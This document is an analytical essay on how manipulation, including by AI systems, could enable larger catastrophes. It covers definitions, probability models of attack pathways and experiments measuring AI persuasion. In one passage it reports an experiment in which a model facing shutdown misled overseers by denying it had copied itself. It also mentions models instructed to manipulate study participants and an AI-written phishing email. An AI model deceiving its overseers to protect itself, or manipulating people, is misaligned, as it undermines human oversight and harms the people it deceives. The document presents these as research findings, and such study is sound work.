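# Manipulation as an Enabler of Other Catastrophes

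## What it means for manipulation to enable a catastrophe

Manipulation changes what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them good reasons. Most of it is small and ordinary, as when a seller hides a fault in a car or a parent uses guilt to pressure a child. In recent years, researchers, AI companies and regulators have begun to treat it as a possible source of very large harms, partly because AI systems can now hold fluent conversations with millions of people at once. Unlike an engineered virus, another danger they consider, manipulation nearly always causes harm through the actions of the people it influences.

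Manipulation can be a standalone harm or an enabler of another harm. It is a standalone harm when a caller poses as a bank's security officer and talks a retired teacher into moving her savings to an account he controls, because she loses everything without anything else having to happen. It is an enabler when the caller poses as a safety inspector and persuades a technician at a plant that stores toxic chemicals to switch off an alarm. The technician loses no money and may never learn that the inspector did not exist, but an attacker now has access he lacked before and could use it to kill people who never heard the lie.

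### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Some philosophers limit the word to honest argument, and others extend it to threats and force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition between these two, and most work on AI now follows something like it. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the quality of the person's own decision. Deception is a form of manipulation in which the speaker instils a false belief. Coercion does not count as persuasion because it leaves the person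 no real choice, typically through a threat of violence.

Each of these borders has cases that nobody has settled.

The standard puzzle about the line between rational persuasion and manipulation involves a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation. She can say that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. Both statements are true and equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) presents the defence that the surgeon has to frame the number somehow. It also gives a reply, which is that passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

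The line between deception and other manipulation blurs when the manipulator exploits emotions. Suppose a recruiter spends weeks stoking a technician's anger at his employer, using only real grievances. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that playing on someone's emotions need not give them a false belief. But the anger may make sabotage seem more justified than it is, and one could fairly say the recruiter planted that false belief.

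A threat to withdraw friendship is hard to classify as manipulation or coercion. If a man tells a friend that he will have nothing more to do with her unless she does as he asks, she can still refuse, so this looks like manipulation. It is usually called emotional blackmail. But if he and his circle are the only people she has, as can happen inside an extremist group, she is much less free to refuse.

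The disagreement goes beyond unusual cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by international experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers disagree about how to identify manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. A test of awareness would exclude nagging and guilt trips, since the target almost always notices them, though many would count as manipulation if the test were whether the influence exploits a weakness. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, includes the result in the definition, describing manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by King's colleagues Akbulut, Elasmar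 and others, holds that manipulation wrongs the target whether or not it succeeds, because it tries to get around the target's reasoning. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a philosophical study of manipulation, suggests that perhaps no definition will capture it.

Experimenters also have difficulty separating manipulation from other persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, sometimes instructing the model to use manipulative tactics. They measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with a group that read information cards, which themselves favoured one side. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because they could not assume that the manipulative parts of a conversation had persuaded people. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review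 of AI persuasion, makes the more general point that there may be no clear line between persuasion and manipulation when a speaker selects facts to support a case.

The distinction between manipulation and honest persuasion matters less for estimating the danger of a catastrophe than for deciding what to do about it. If a technician switches off an alarm, the effect is the same whether a lie, a guilt trip or an honest argument persuaded him. Estimating the danger therefore requires knowing how likely a message is to work, whatever form of persuasion it uses. But the distinction affects which safeguards are practical. A company can train an AI system not to lie or prey on loneliness, but training it not to give good reasons would make it useless.

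Akbulut and colleagues count the outcome of manipulation as harmful when the change in belief or behaviour damages the target's own interests. This covers the teacher but not the technician, whose interests may be unharmed while strangers die. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, is broader and includes significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons". Any study that measures only what happens to the people in the conversation will leave out most of the harm done when manipulation enables a catastrophe.

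### Pathways and steps

A pathway is a sequence of steps that must all occur for a particular large harm to happen. For the chemical plant the steps might be forming the plan, getting past the alarm, taking the material and releasing it where people are. An enabler is a capability that does its harm by making a step in some other pathway more likely. If each step has some chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of the whole harm is the product of those chances:

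P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack requires three steps, the second of which is deceiving a technician, and the chances of completing each in turn are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 (invented numbers). The chance of completing all three is 0.01. A better liar who raises the second step from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the total to 0.02. But if the last step is close to impossible, doubling the second adds almost nothing to the total, and if the attacker could have bribed the technician anyway, the lie may not have raised the chance of the second step at all. Finding the limiting step, the one whose realistic improvement would raise the total most, requires a separate test.

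OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most dangerous AI capabilities, lists "long-range autonomy" among the abilities under study. A model with this ability could carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access. In this example, the harm comes from the cyberattack, and the deception gives the attacker access at one step.

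### How large is a catastrophe?

OpenAI has published two different thresholds for harm. Its 2025 framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower in the later document, mostly because OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI still uses the older framework for its own judgement of the most serious risks.

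The wording matters as much as the numbers. "Materially contribute" covers enablers: a model that wrote the inspector's script could contribute to deaths without releasing anything. "A single incident" narrows the definition. If false rumours about a vaccine add several thousand deaths to an epidemic over two winters, the total passes the 2025 threshold for deaths, but it is hard to attribute them to one incident. The same phrase excludes the ordinary fraud, however many teachers lose their savings, unless one scheme takes a billion dollars. Counts of deaths and dollars also don't measure whether a country's citizens have stopped forming their own opinions, so anyone who considers that outcome catastrophic has to argue for it on other grounds.

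### Three routes from message to harm

A message can contribute to a larger harm by recruiting a few people whose help is needed, such as a chemist for a plot, officers for a coup, or someone with a pass for a break-in. Few people need to be persuaded, but each must take a risk, break a rule or betray colleagues. Average effects on opinion reveal little about this danger, because a message that fails to persuade 999 technicians can still succeed by persuading one, unless one of the 999 reports it. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email that an AI model wrote to a researcher on AI and cybersecurity, using an AI-made profile of the target. The email praises a recent paper, proposes a collaboration and includes a link to click. Clicking a link is a much smaller request than joining a plot, but the method of studying one person and writing for that person also applies to recruitment.

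Other harms require a change in the behaviour of a large public. Each person does something small, such as skipping a vaccination, and the damage comes from the number who do it. A shift of one percentage point would be a disappointing result in a laboratory study of persuasion, but in a population of ten million it is 100,000 people. It is difficult to reach the whole population, compete with rival messages, and make the effect last until it matters.

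Manipulation can also enable a catastrophe by misleading one person who makes a critical decision. A commander with ten minutes to respond might believe a forged video of an attack, or an engineer might believe an AI system that falsely denies having copied itself to another server. A false belief about one fact is enough if it lasts until the decision, and no deep conviction has to change. One experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe resembled the engineer's case. The researchers told Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs and then sent it messages suggesting that its operators would shut it down and replace it. When a message from "management" asked about a copy that seemed to have ended up on another server, the model reasoned that vagueness was the best approach and replied that it could not copy itself. Because the model had been told to protect its goal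 at all costs, this is weak evidence about what models do unprompted, but it illustrates how a model could mislead the person overseeing it.

These routes call for different evidence. A survey experiment on political opinions bears on the mass route and only faintly on the other two.

### Dangerous as an enabler, by itself, or hardly at all

Many people who worry about AI and manipulation think manipulation is dangerous mainly because it enables other catastrophes. Daniel Kokotajlo made an early case for this view in *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 Center on Long-Term Risk essay that he labelled speculation. The essay covers software that tests and targets propaganda, news feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a user on how to persuade someone. Kokotajlo expected these tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, with a moderate net loss in society's ability to reason together.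 He argued that this loss would still matter because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving every other problem, which would make the tools a risk factor for world war, revolution, terrorism and the mishandling of AI itself. This is a looser sense of enabling than in the technician's case, because the tools make many pathways somewhat more likely at once without supplying a particular step. The looser claim is harder to refute and much harder to measure than the claim that persuasion completes an identifiable step, which can at least be checked pathway by pathway.

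Others hold that manipulation could be catastrophic by itself, through the mass loss of self-government or lasting control over what people think. An early form of this view appears in the same essay, where Kokotajlo argued that ideologies would use persuasion tools on their own followers as well as on outsiders, and that larger ideologies would have more money and data to build better tools. The likely result is fewer, stronger ideologies that are very hard to leave. This would be permanent because people whose opinions someone else has set would see no reason to want their own back. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that this cluster of problems is more important than aligning AI with human aims. Regulators also treat manipulation as a serious risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as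 one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

There are two good objections to the claim that manipulation could cause a catastrophe by itself. First, rival groups would have the tools too and could keep one another in check (Kokotajlo considered a related hope, that truth would win out when every side argues well, and thought it possible but improbable). Second, lasting control of opinion seems to need somebody who can keep competing voices out. If a government does that with police and censors, manipulation has only helped it hold power, and so begins to look like an enabler again. The claim is strongest where nobody seizes power and people gradually hand their judgement over to systems that shape it.

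The remaining position is that manipulation is a minor factor in either role. Its best support comes from Bengio and colleagues, who found limited systematic evidence that real-world AI manipulation is widespread, or more effective than human-written content. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the flagged misleading content that social media users see is classified as AI-generated. Manipulation may have little effect because distributing a message often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in an experiment, and they also hear other views.

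Those are strong reasons to doubt a sudden revolution in mass propaganda, but they apply poorly to the other routes. Distribution is hardly an obstacle when the audience is one technician or one commander, and a target with ten minutes to decide may hear no other view. Statistics on shared posts would not capture a successful approach to either of them. A sceptic about those cases would have to argue instead that an attacker without a persuasive lie will get the same help with money or a threat, or will do without it.

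## How to tell whether persuasion is the limiting step

A sceptic can accept that persuasion plays a part in many plots but doubt that improving it would make any of them much more likely to succeed. Simple arithmetic settles some of this dispute by showing how much improving one step could raise a plot's overall chance of success.

### A pathway as a product

Imagine plotters who want to attack a city with a chemical weapon and need a skilled chemist to make it. All the numbers that follow are invented. Plots of this kind begin at a rate of 0.01 a year, or one a century. The plotters find a skilled recruit with probability 0.2, the weapon then works with probability 0.1, and they avoid detection for long enough to use it with probability 0.3. The expected number of successful attacks is

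0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00006 a year,

or about one every 17,000 years.

Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the total to 0.00012, but some steps have more room to improve than others. No probability can exceed 1, so improving a step with probability p can multiply the total by at most 1/p. A recruiter who never failed would raise the total fivefold, and a weapon that never failed would raise it tenfold.

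| Step | Invented value | Yearly total if the value rises by 0.1 | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots begun per year | 0.01 | not comparable (a rate) | no limit |
| Skilled recruit found | 0.2 | 0.00009 | 5 |
| Weapon works | 0.1 | 0.00012 | 10 |
| Detection avoided | 0.3 | 0.00008 | 3.3 |

Nuclear engineers use the same ceiling to decide which parts of a reactor they most need to keep reliable. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called it "risk achievement worth". *Importance of Basic Events* (Haugen and Rausand) defines it as the risk when an event is certain to happen, divided by the actual risk. If the risk is simply the product of the probabilities of each step, that ratio is 1/p, where p is the event's probability.

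The limiting step depends on how much each step can realistically be improved, not on how much room it has to improve. Suppose the best available AI could raise the probability of successful recruitment from 0.2 to 0.3, but the probability of technical success only from 0.1 to 0.12. Better recruitment would then raise the overall probability of success by 50%, and better technical work would raise it by 20%, even though guaranteeing technical success would raise it tenfold and guaranteeing recruitment only fivefold.

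*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) drew on earlier work about reliability and made economists familiar with the idea that one weak step can ruin a whole product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model a firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. By the same logic, five enthusiastic amateurs may not be able to replace one chemist. Improving one step is also worth more when the other steps are good. Doubling recruitment adds 0.00006 attacks a year if the weapon works one time in ten, and 0.0006 if it always works. Persuasion can therefore become more dangerous without improving, because other obstacles fall. When several steps improve together, it is harder to work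 out how much each one contributed.

The rate at which plots begin has no ceiling of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates this rate separately from the chance of success, to capture the different ways AI affects risk, and splits it into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. The companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes "efficacy uplift", a higher chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. An AI system that deceives people no better than an ordinary con artist can still provide volume uplift if it holds a thousand conversations at once. Persuasion can also create new plotters. If propaganda raised the rate in the example from one plot a century to five, it would raise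 the risk as much as a recruiter who never failed.

### When something else can do the same job

The simple product assumes that the plotters must find a chemist. Now suppose an AI system could supply the expertise instead, with probability 0.5, whether or not the recruiter succeeds. The plotters lack expertise only if both routes fail, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the expertise step rises to

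1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If a better recruiter now raises the chance of finding a chemist from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of completing the step rises only from 0.6 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. That is a gain of 17%, compared with 100% before. The largest possible gain from better recruiting also falls, from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The attack has meanwhile become three times as likely, because the expertise step went from 0.2 to 0.6. A substitute therefore makes the world more dangerous even though it makes persuasion less important. Persuasion's contribution can also grow in absolute terms. If the same AI also raised the chance that the weapon works from 0.1 to 0.3, doubling recruitment would add 0.00009 attacks a year, compared with 0.00006 without AI.

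How much a substitute matters depends on which cases it works in. If the AI helped only where recruitment would have failed, the step's probability of success would start at 0.7. Doubling the recruiter's success rate would then raise it to 0.9, a 29% increase, provided the new recruits also came from cases the AI could not handle. If instead the AI succeeded wherever the recruiter did, doubling the recruiter's success rate would add nothing. Murray and colleagues also model choices in which taking one route closes the others, as when a thief who smuggles data out through an insider can't risk a second method. A plotter who knows the odds will then pick the AI at 0.5 over the recruiter at 0.2. Raising the recruiter's success rate to 0.4 would change nothing, but raising it to 0.6 would lead the plotter to choose the recruiter.

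Similarly, in economics, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* argues that a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially if the inputs complement one another, but that if the inputs can easily replace one another, output depends disproportionately on the best performers. Persuasion can be a weak link in the first kind of process, but in the second it matters only if it is among the best ways of getting the job done.

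### Four questions to ask of any pathway

The arithmetic suggests four questions.

1. Is persuasion needed, or can something replace it? Money, threats, theft and automation are the usual candidates. Murray and colleagues give a typical case from computer security, where an attacker can get into a system by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the software, and can try both.

2. How much room does the step have? Murray and colleagues don't bother to estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. At 85%, even a perfect improvement would add only 18% to the total.

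3. Can better persuasion move the step? The invented 0.2 for recruitment might combine a 0.25 chance of locating a suitable chemist with a 0.8 chance that the chemist agrees. Perfect persuasion would then add only a quarter. If the figures were the other way round, it could multiply the total by four. Splitting a step like this is informative but has a cost, because, as Murray and colleagues point out, experts who estimate the pieces separately may be imagining different scenarios.

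4. Does moving the step worsen another one? Suppose each person the plotters approach joins with probability 0.02, reports them with probability 0.03, and otherwise does nothing. After n approaches the chance that someone has joined and nobody has reported them is 0.97ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ. That comes to 14% for ten approaches and 19% for twenty, but it falls back to 17% for forty. A machine that only sends more messages soon stops helping. One that makes people likelier to join without making them likelier to report keeps helping.

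Improving one step can also help another. An unusually persuasive recruiter may attract a better chemist, which raises the chance that the weapon works. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out one such link, which is that more attackers may try if they expect to succeed.

Answers to these questions are only as good as the description of the pathway, and many descriptions of AI risk include no numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, maps the pathway from hazard to harm as a flowchart and doesn't aim to quantify the risk. A flowchart can show that persuasion is a step on the pathway, but not that it is the limiting step. Where numbers exist, they are usually expert estimates, because there are few past cases to count.

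*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2000) warns that an incomplete model distorts the ranking of components, and that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. Both warnings apply here. Persuasion is an obvious candidate for the second problem, because a plotter may have to recruit a chemist, reassure a wary supplier and lie to a police officer. If better lying raised the chance of success at each of these steps by only a quarter, the chance of succeeding at all three would nearly double.

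The method suits discrete plots best. Murray and colleagues intend it to cover harmful manipulation, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks and don't claim that it works for diffuse risks whose effects cascade over time. A gradual decline in a society's ability to reason would be hard to write as a product of steps.

### The case that persuasion is seldom the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown because the limiting step was reaching people. False stories were already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. Most were consumed by a small group of very active users, who were typically strong partisans or distrusted institutions. Few people were looking for misinformation they couldn't find, so producing more of it would change little. Making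 it more convincing would also have little effect, because most people would never see it. Generative AI could help reliable news outlets too, so misinformation's appeal would have to increase 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to give misinformation the advantage.

This argument fits the product model well. Suppose a false claim has to be written, reach its audience and convince them, and say, for illustration, that the probabilities of these steps are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.1. Perfect writing would multiply the overall chance of success by about 1.05, while perfect distribution would multiply it by 20. An AI that helps only with the writing could therefore increase the risk very little.

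*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) draws on Mercier's view that even when people see a message, mass persuasion mostly fails if it goes against their incentives, preferences or values. People also tend to trust their own experience and intuitions over what others tell them. Health campaigns against smoking, for instance, achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. This is evidence that people resist persuasion, but also that persuasion has a substitute, since a government can reduce smoking more with a tax than with a campaign.

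These two arguments have different consequences in the model. If persuasive text is already cheap to produce, the writing step has no room to improve. If people resist persuasion, the convincing step usually fails, so it has a lot of room to improve. Resistance is still a reason to doubt that AI can raise that step's chance of success, and testing this requires measuring AI's persuasive effects. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that the most advanced models can change people's opinions but expects little effect on elections, partly because the people in the experiments were paid to talk to the AI and voters are not.

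Some of the sceptics' premises may not hold in the future or in other places. Their 2023 evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, as they acknowledged. They also set aside the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people at scale and then mislead them, which they called entirely speculative at the time. By 2025, Simon and Altay were describing growing use of chatbots for search and as personal assistants. Whoever controls an assistant that people already consult does not have to pay to reach them, so reaching people, which the sceptics regarded as the bottleneck, would be mostly complete before any manipulation began.

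People's wariness also helps when a plot needs them to believe a lie, but not when the harm comes from people ignoring a true warning. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news.

### The case that persuasion sometimes is

Many large harms can't happen unless particular people agree to do something, such as a laboratory worker handing over a sample or a soldier obeying an order. An attacker who lacks that agreement may have no other way to proceed. Attackers can often buy or force agreement, but both methods have drawbacks that a convincing lie avoids.

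Bribery and threats can substitute for persuasion and still work less well. An offer of money alerts the target that something is wrong, and anyone who refuses becomes a witness. A threat gives its victim a reason to go to the police, and it works only while the attacker can carry it out. Threats are also better at getting obedience than good work, since a chemist working under duress can spoil a batch and blame the equipment. Suppose bribery raised the chance of finding a recruit from 0.2 to 0.4 but cut the chance of avoiding detection from 0.3 to 0.1. The product of the two would fall from 0.06 to 0.04, so the plotters would do better to keep persuading.

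This shows that consent can be necessary and hard to replace, but not that a more skilful persuader would get it. Mercier's point about incentives and values applies most strongly to the chemist, who has every reason to refuse to help kill thousands of strangers. Perhaps one chemist in ten thousand would agree because he already hates the same people as the plotters. The plotters would then mostly need to find him, and a system that searches personal data could help them more than a persuasive one.

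The technician who switches off an alarm for a false safety inspector is a different case, because the lie makes the request look like part of his job rather than something against his values. The inspector also doesn't need to build trust, since the technician already trusts real inspectors. Simon and Altay themselves note that people quickly accept surprising news from sources they trust, as when they learned that Queen Elizabeth II had died. The general evidence that minds are hard to change is therefore less reassuring about requests that an attacker can disguise as routine.

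Persuasion is most plausibly the limiting step when a plot depends on one person's unwitting help and the attacker has no easier way to get it. When the person has to know what he is joining, persuasion has plenty of room to improve, but AI may barely improve it. Both kinds of help also matter less if AI gets good enough to do the work itself, because the attacker then doesn't need anyone to agree to do it.

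## How far AI systems can change beliefs and behaviour

To estimate how much AI could help a plot at the persuasion step, we need to know how well AI persuades. Researchers have tried to measure this in large online experiments, most of which follow the same plan. Volunteers rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. They then exchange text messages with an AI model told to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group talks to an AI about something harmless or has no conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the scale.

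An effect of ten points is an average, so it does not establish how many people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by ten points, or a tenth of the group may have moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not change.

### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments of this kind, which tested 19 AI models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Among models in their standard form, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 11.8 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

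Some ways of making a model more persuasive worked much better than others. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Giving it personal information about the participant, which many people fear as a tool of AI propaganda, added only 0.4. Telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence raised the effect by 27%, compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

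In one form of post-training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies change minds. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This raised a small, openly available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. An attacker might therefore not need the best commercial model, and so could avoid its safeguards. But the attacker would need thousands of conversations with measured results for training, and these seem hard to get for recruiting chemists.

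The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered most for persuasion, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong.

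### Debaters and fundraisers

Plotters can already persuade people themselves, so the uplift from AI depends on whether it persuades better than a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people. Both the models and the people argued about UK policy by text with volunteers who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

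| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching did not improve the debaters' results by a statistically significant amount, and no individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

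The AI won largely because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, but it seemed more human to the people it talked to. An AI posing as a safety inspector has to pass as a person, so it may have to write at human speed and length and lose this advantage, though it could still make more attempts than a human.

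Participants were almost unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the persuader had lied. These claims were about public policy, which few people can check during a chat. A technician may find it easier to check whether an inspector exists, if he thinks to do so.

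The same researchers then tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and gave each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Much of the AI's advantage came from donors giving larger amounts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and this is the more relevant figure for a plot that needs someone to agree.

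### Whether manipulation works and whether a model tries it

The experiments with debaters and fundraisers measured efficacy, or how well a model's attempts at influence work. Google DeepMind's 2026 study of Gemini 3 Pro also measured propensity, or how often a model tries to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation, and told it to manipulate people in some conversations and not to deceive them in the rest.

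The nine experiments covered three topics in the UK, the US and India. In the public policy task, participants gave their view on a national issue and could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a civic group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

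The table compares the control group, who read cards arguing for one side, with people who talked to the AI when it was instructed to manipulate them. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side the cards or the AI favoured.

| Subject | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: AI | Committed money: cards | Committed money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
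| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed many more minds than the cards did on finance, and somewhat more on health. The effect on money was much smaller, and only the finance result was large enough to rule out chance with confidence. Even a move from 49 to 51 on the scale counted as changing sides, so the percentages do not measure how strongly people held their new views.

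The AI performed worst on health. When it wasn't told to manipulate, it strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. But the health cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive and so harder to beat. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. These results are a poor guide to persuasion about vaccines, which raise different fears from a sleeping tablet.

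King notes that success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a developer cannot assume that a model's result on investment advice holds for politics, let alone for recruitment to a crime. Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. The judging model did well on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of harder ones, so the exact rates are uncertain.

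On public policy, the more manipulative version of the AI changed minds about as often as the other version. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt their sources were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the results do not show that any tactic works.

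The danger from AI manipulation depends on whether it works (efficacy) and, in some pathways, on whether the model attempts it without being asked (propensity). A criminal who wants to deceive a technician can tell an AI to lie, so the danger depends on whether the lies work. Propensity also matters when nobody has asked for manipulation, as when an AI misleads the people supervising it.

### When the target is another model

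Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a model as the target instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the attitude reversal test, one model tried to move another, which played a voter, towards a chosen position. Any movement towards that position counted as a success, and the models succeeded in 82% to 99% of conversations. In a second test, the models tried to change how the voter voted, with success rates of 65% to 94%.

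The two tests ranked the models differently. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate on attitudes and the highest on votes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on attitudes but came seventh on votes. If persuasive ability were a single quantity, two tests this similar should have produced more similar rankings.

The results also depend heavily on the target. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to hold its position more firmly, and the average shift that eight persuaders achieved fell by 62%. They attribute its original weakness to training that rewards models for pleasing users. An earlier edition of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), compared model voters with human ones and found the models easier to persuade, though the pattern across persuaders was similar. Automated tests may therefore help a developer notice that a new model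 is more persuasive than the last one, but they cannot show how many people it would persuade.

A test that measures only stated opinion is weak evidence of whether AI can persuade people to take serious personal risks, even if the subjects are human. An engineer who hands over a password could lose his job or go to prison, whereas a volunteer who moves a slider from 40 to 60 has nothing to lose and may never think about the question again. A test in which a model plays a voter has a similar weakness, because the model has no interests at stake and will not have to live under the policy it votes for.

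### Four gaps between the laboratory and a pathway

The need to get a person's attention is the easiest gap to overlook, because the experiments paid people to take part. In the contest with debaters, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation. Few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that long. If, for illustration, one in a hundred people who received a message went on to have such a conversation, an effect of 13 points per conversation would average 0.13 points across everyone contacted. The false safety inspector would have less trouble getting attention than someone who wants a chemist to discuss mass murder with him for weeks.

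Changing people's stated opinions does not necessarily change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 UK adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament that people had to sign with their name and email address. AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Arguing from facts about the issue had the greatest effect on opinion but the smallest on signing. A mixture of tactics, including emotional appeals and small requests that led to larger ones, won the most signatures.

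The researchers found no evidence of a correlation between how much the AI conversation changed people's opinions and how much it changed their actions. They compared only 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 8 in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the finding makes it doubtful that opinion experiments can show which AI would be the better recruiter.

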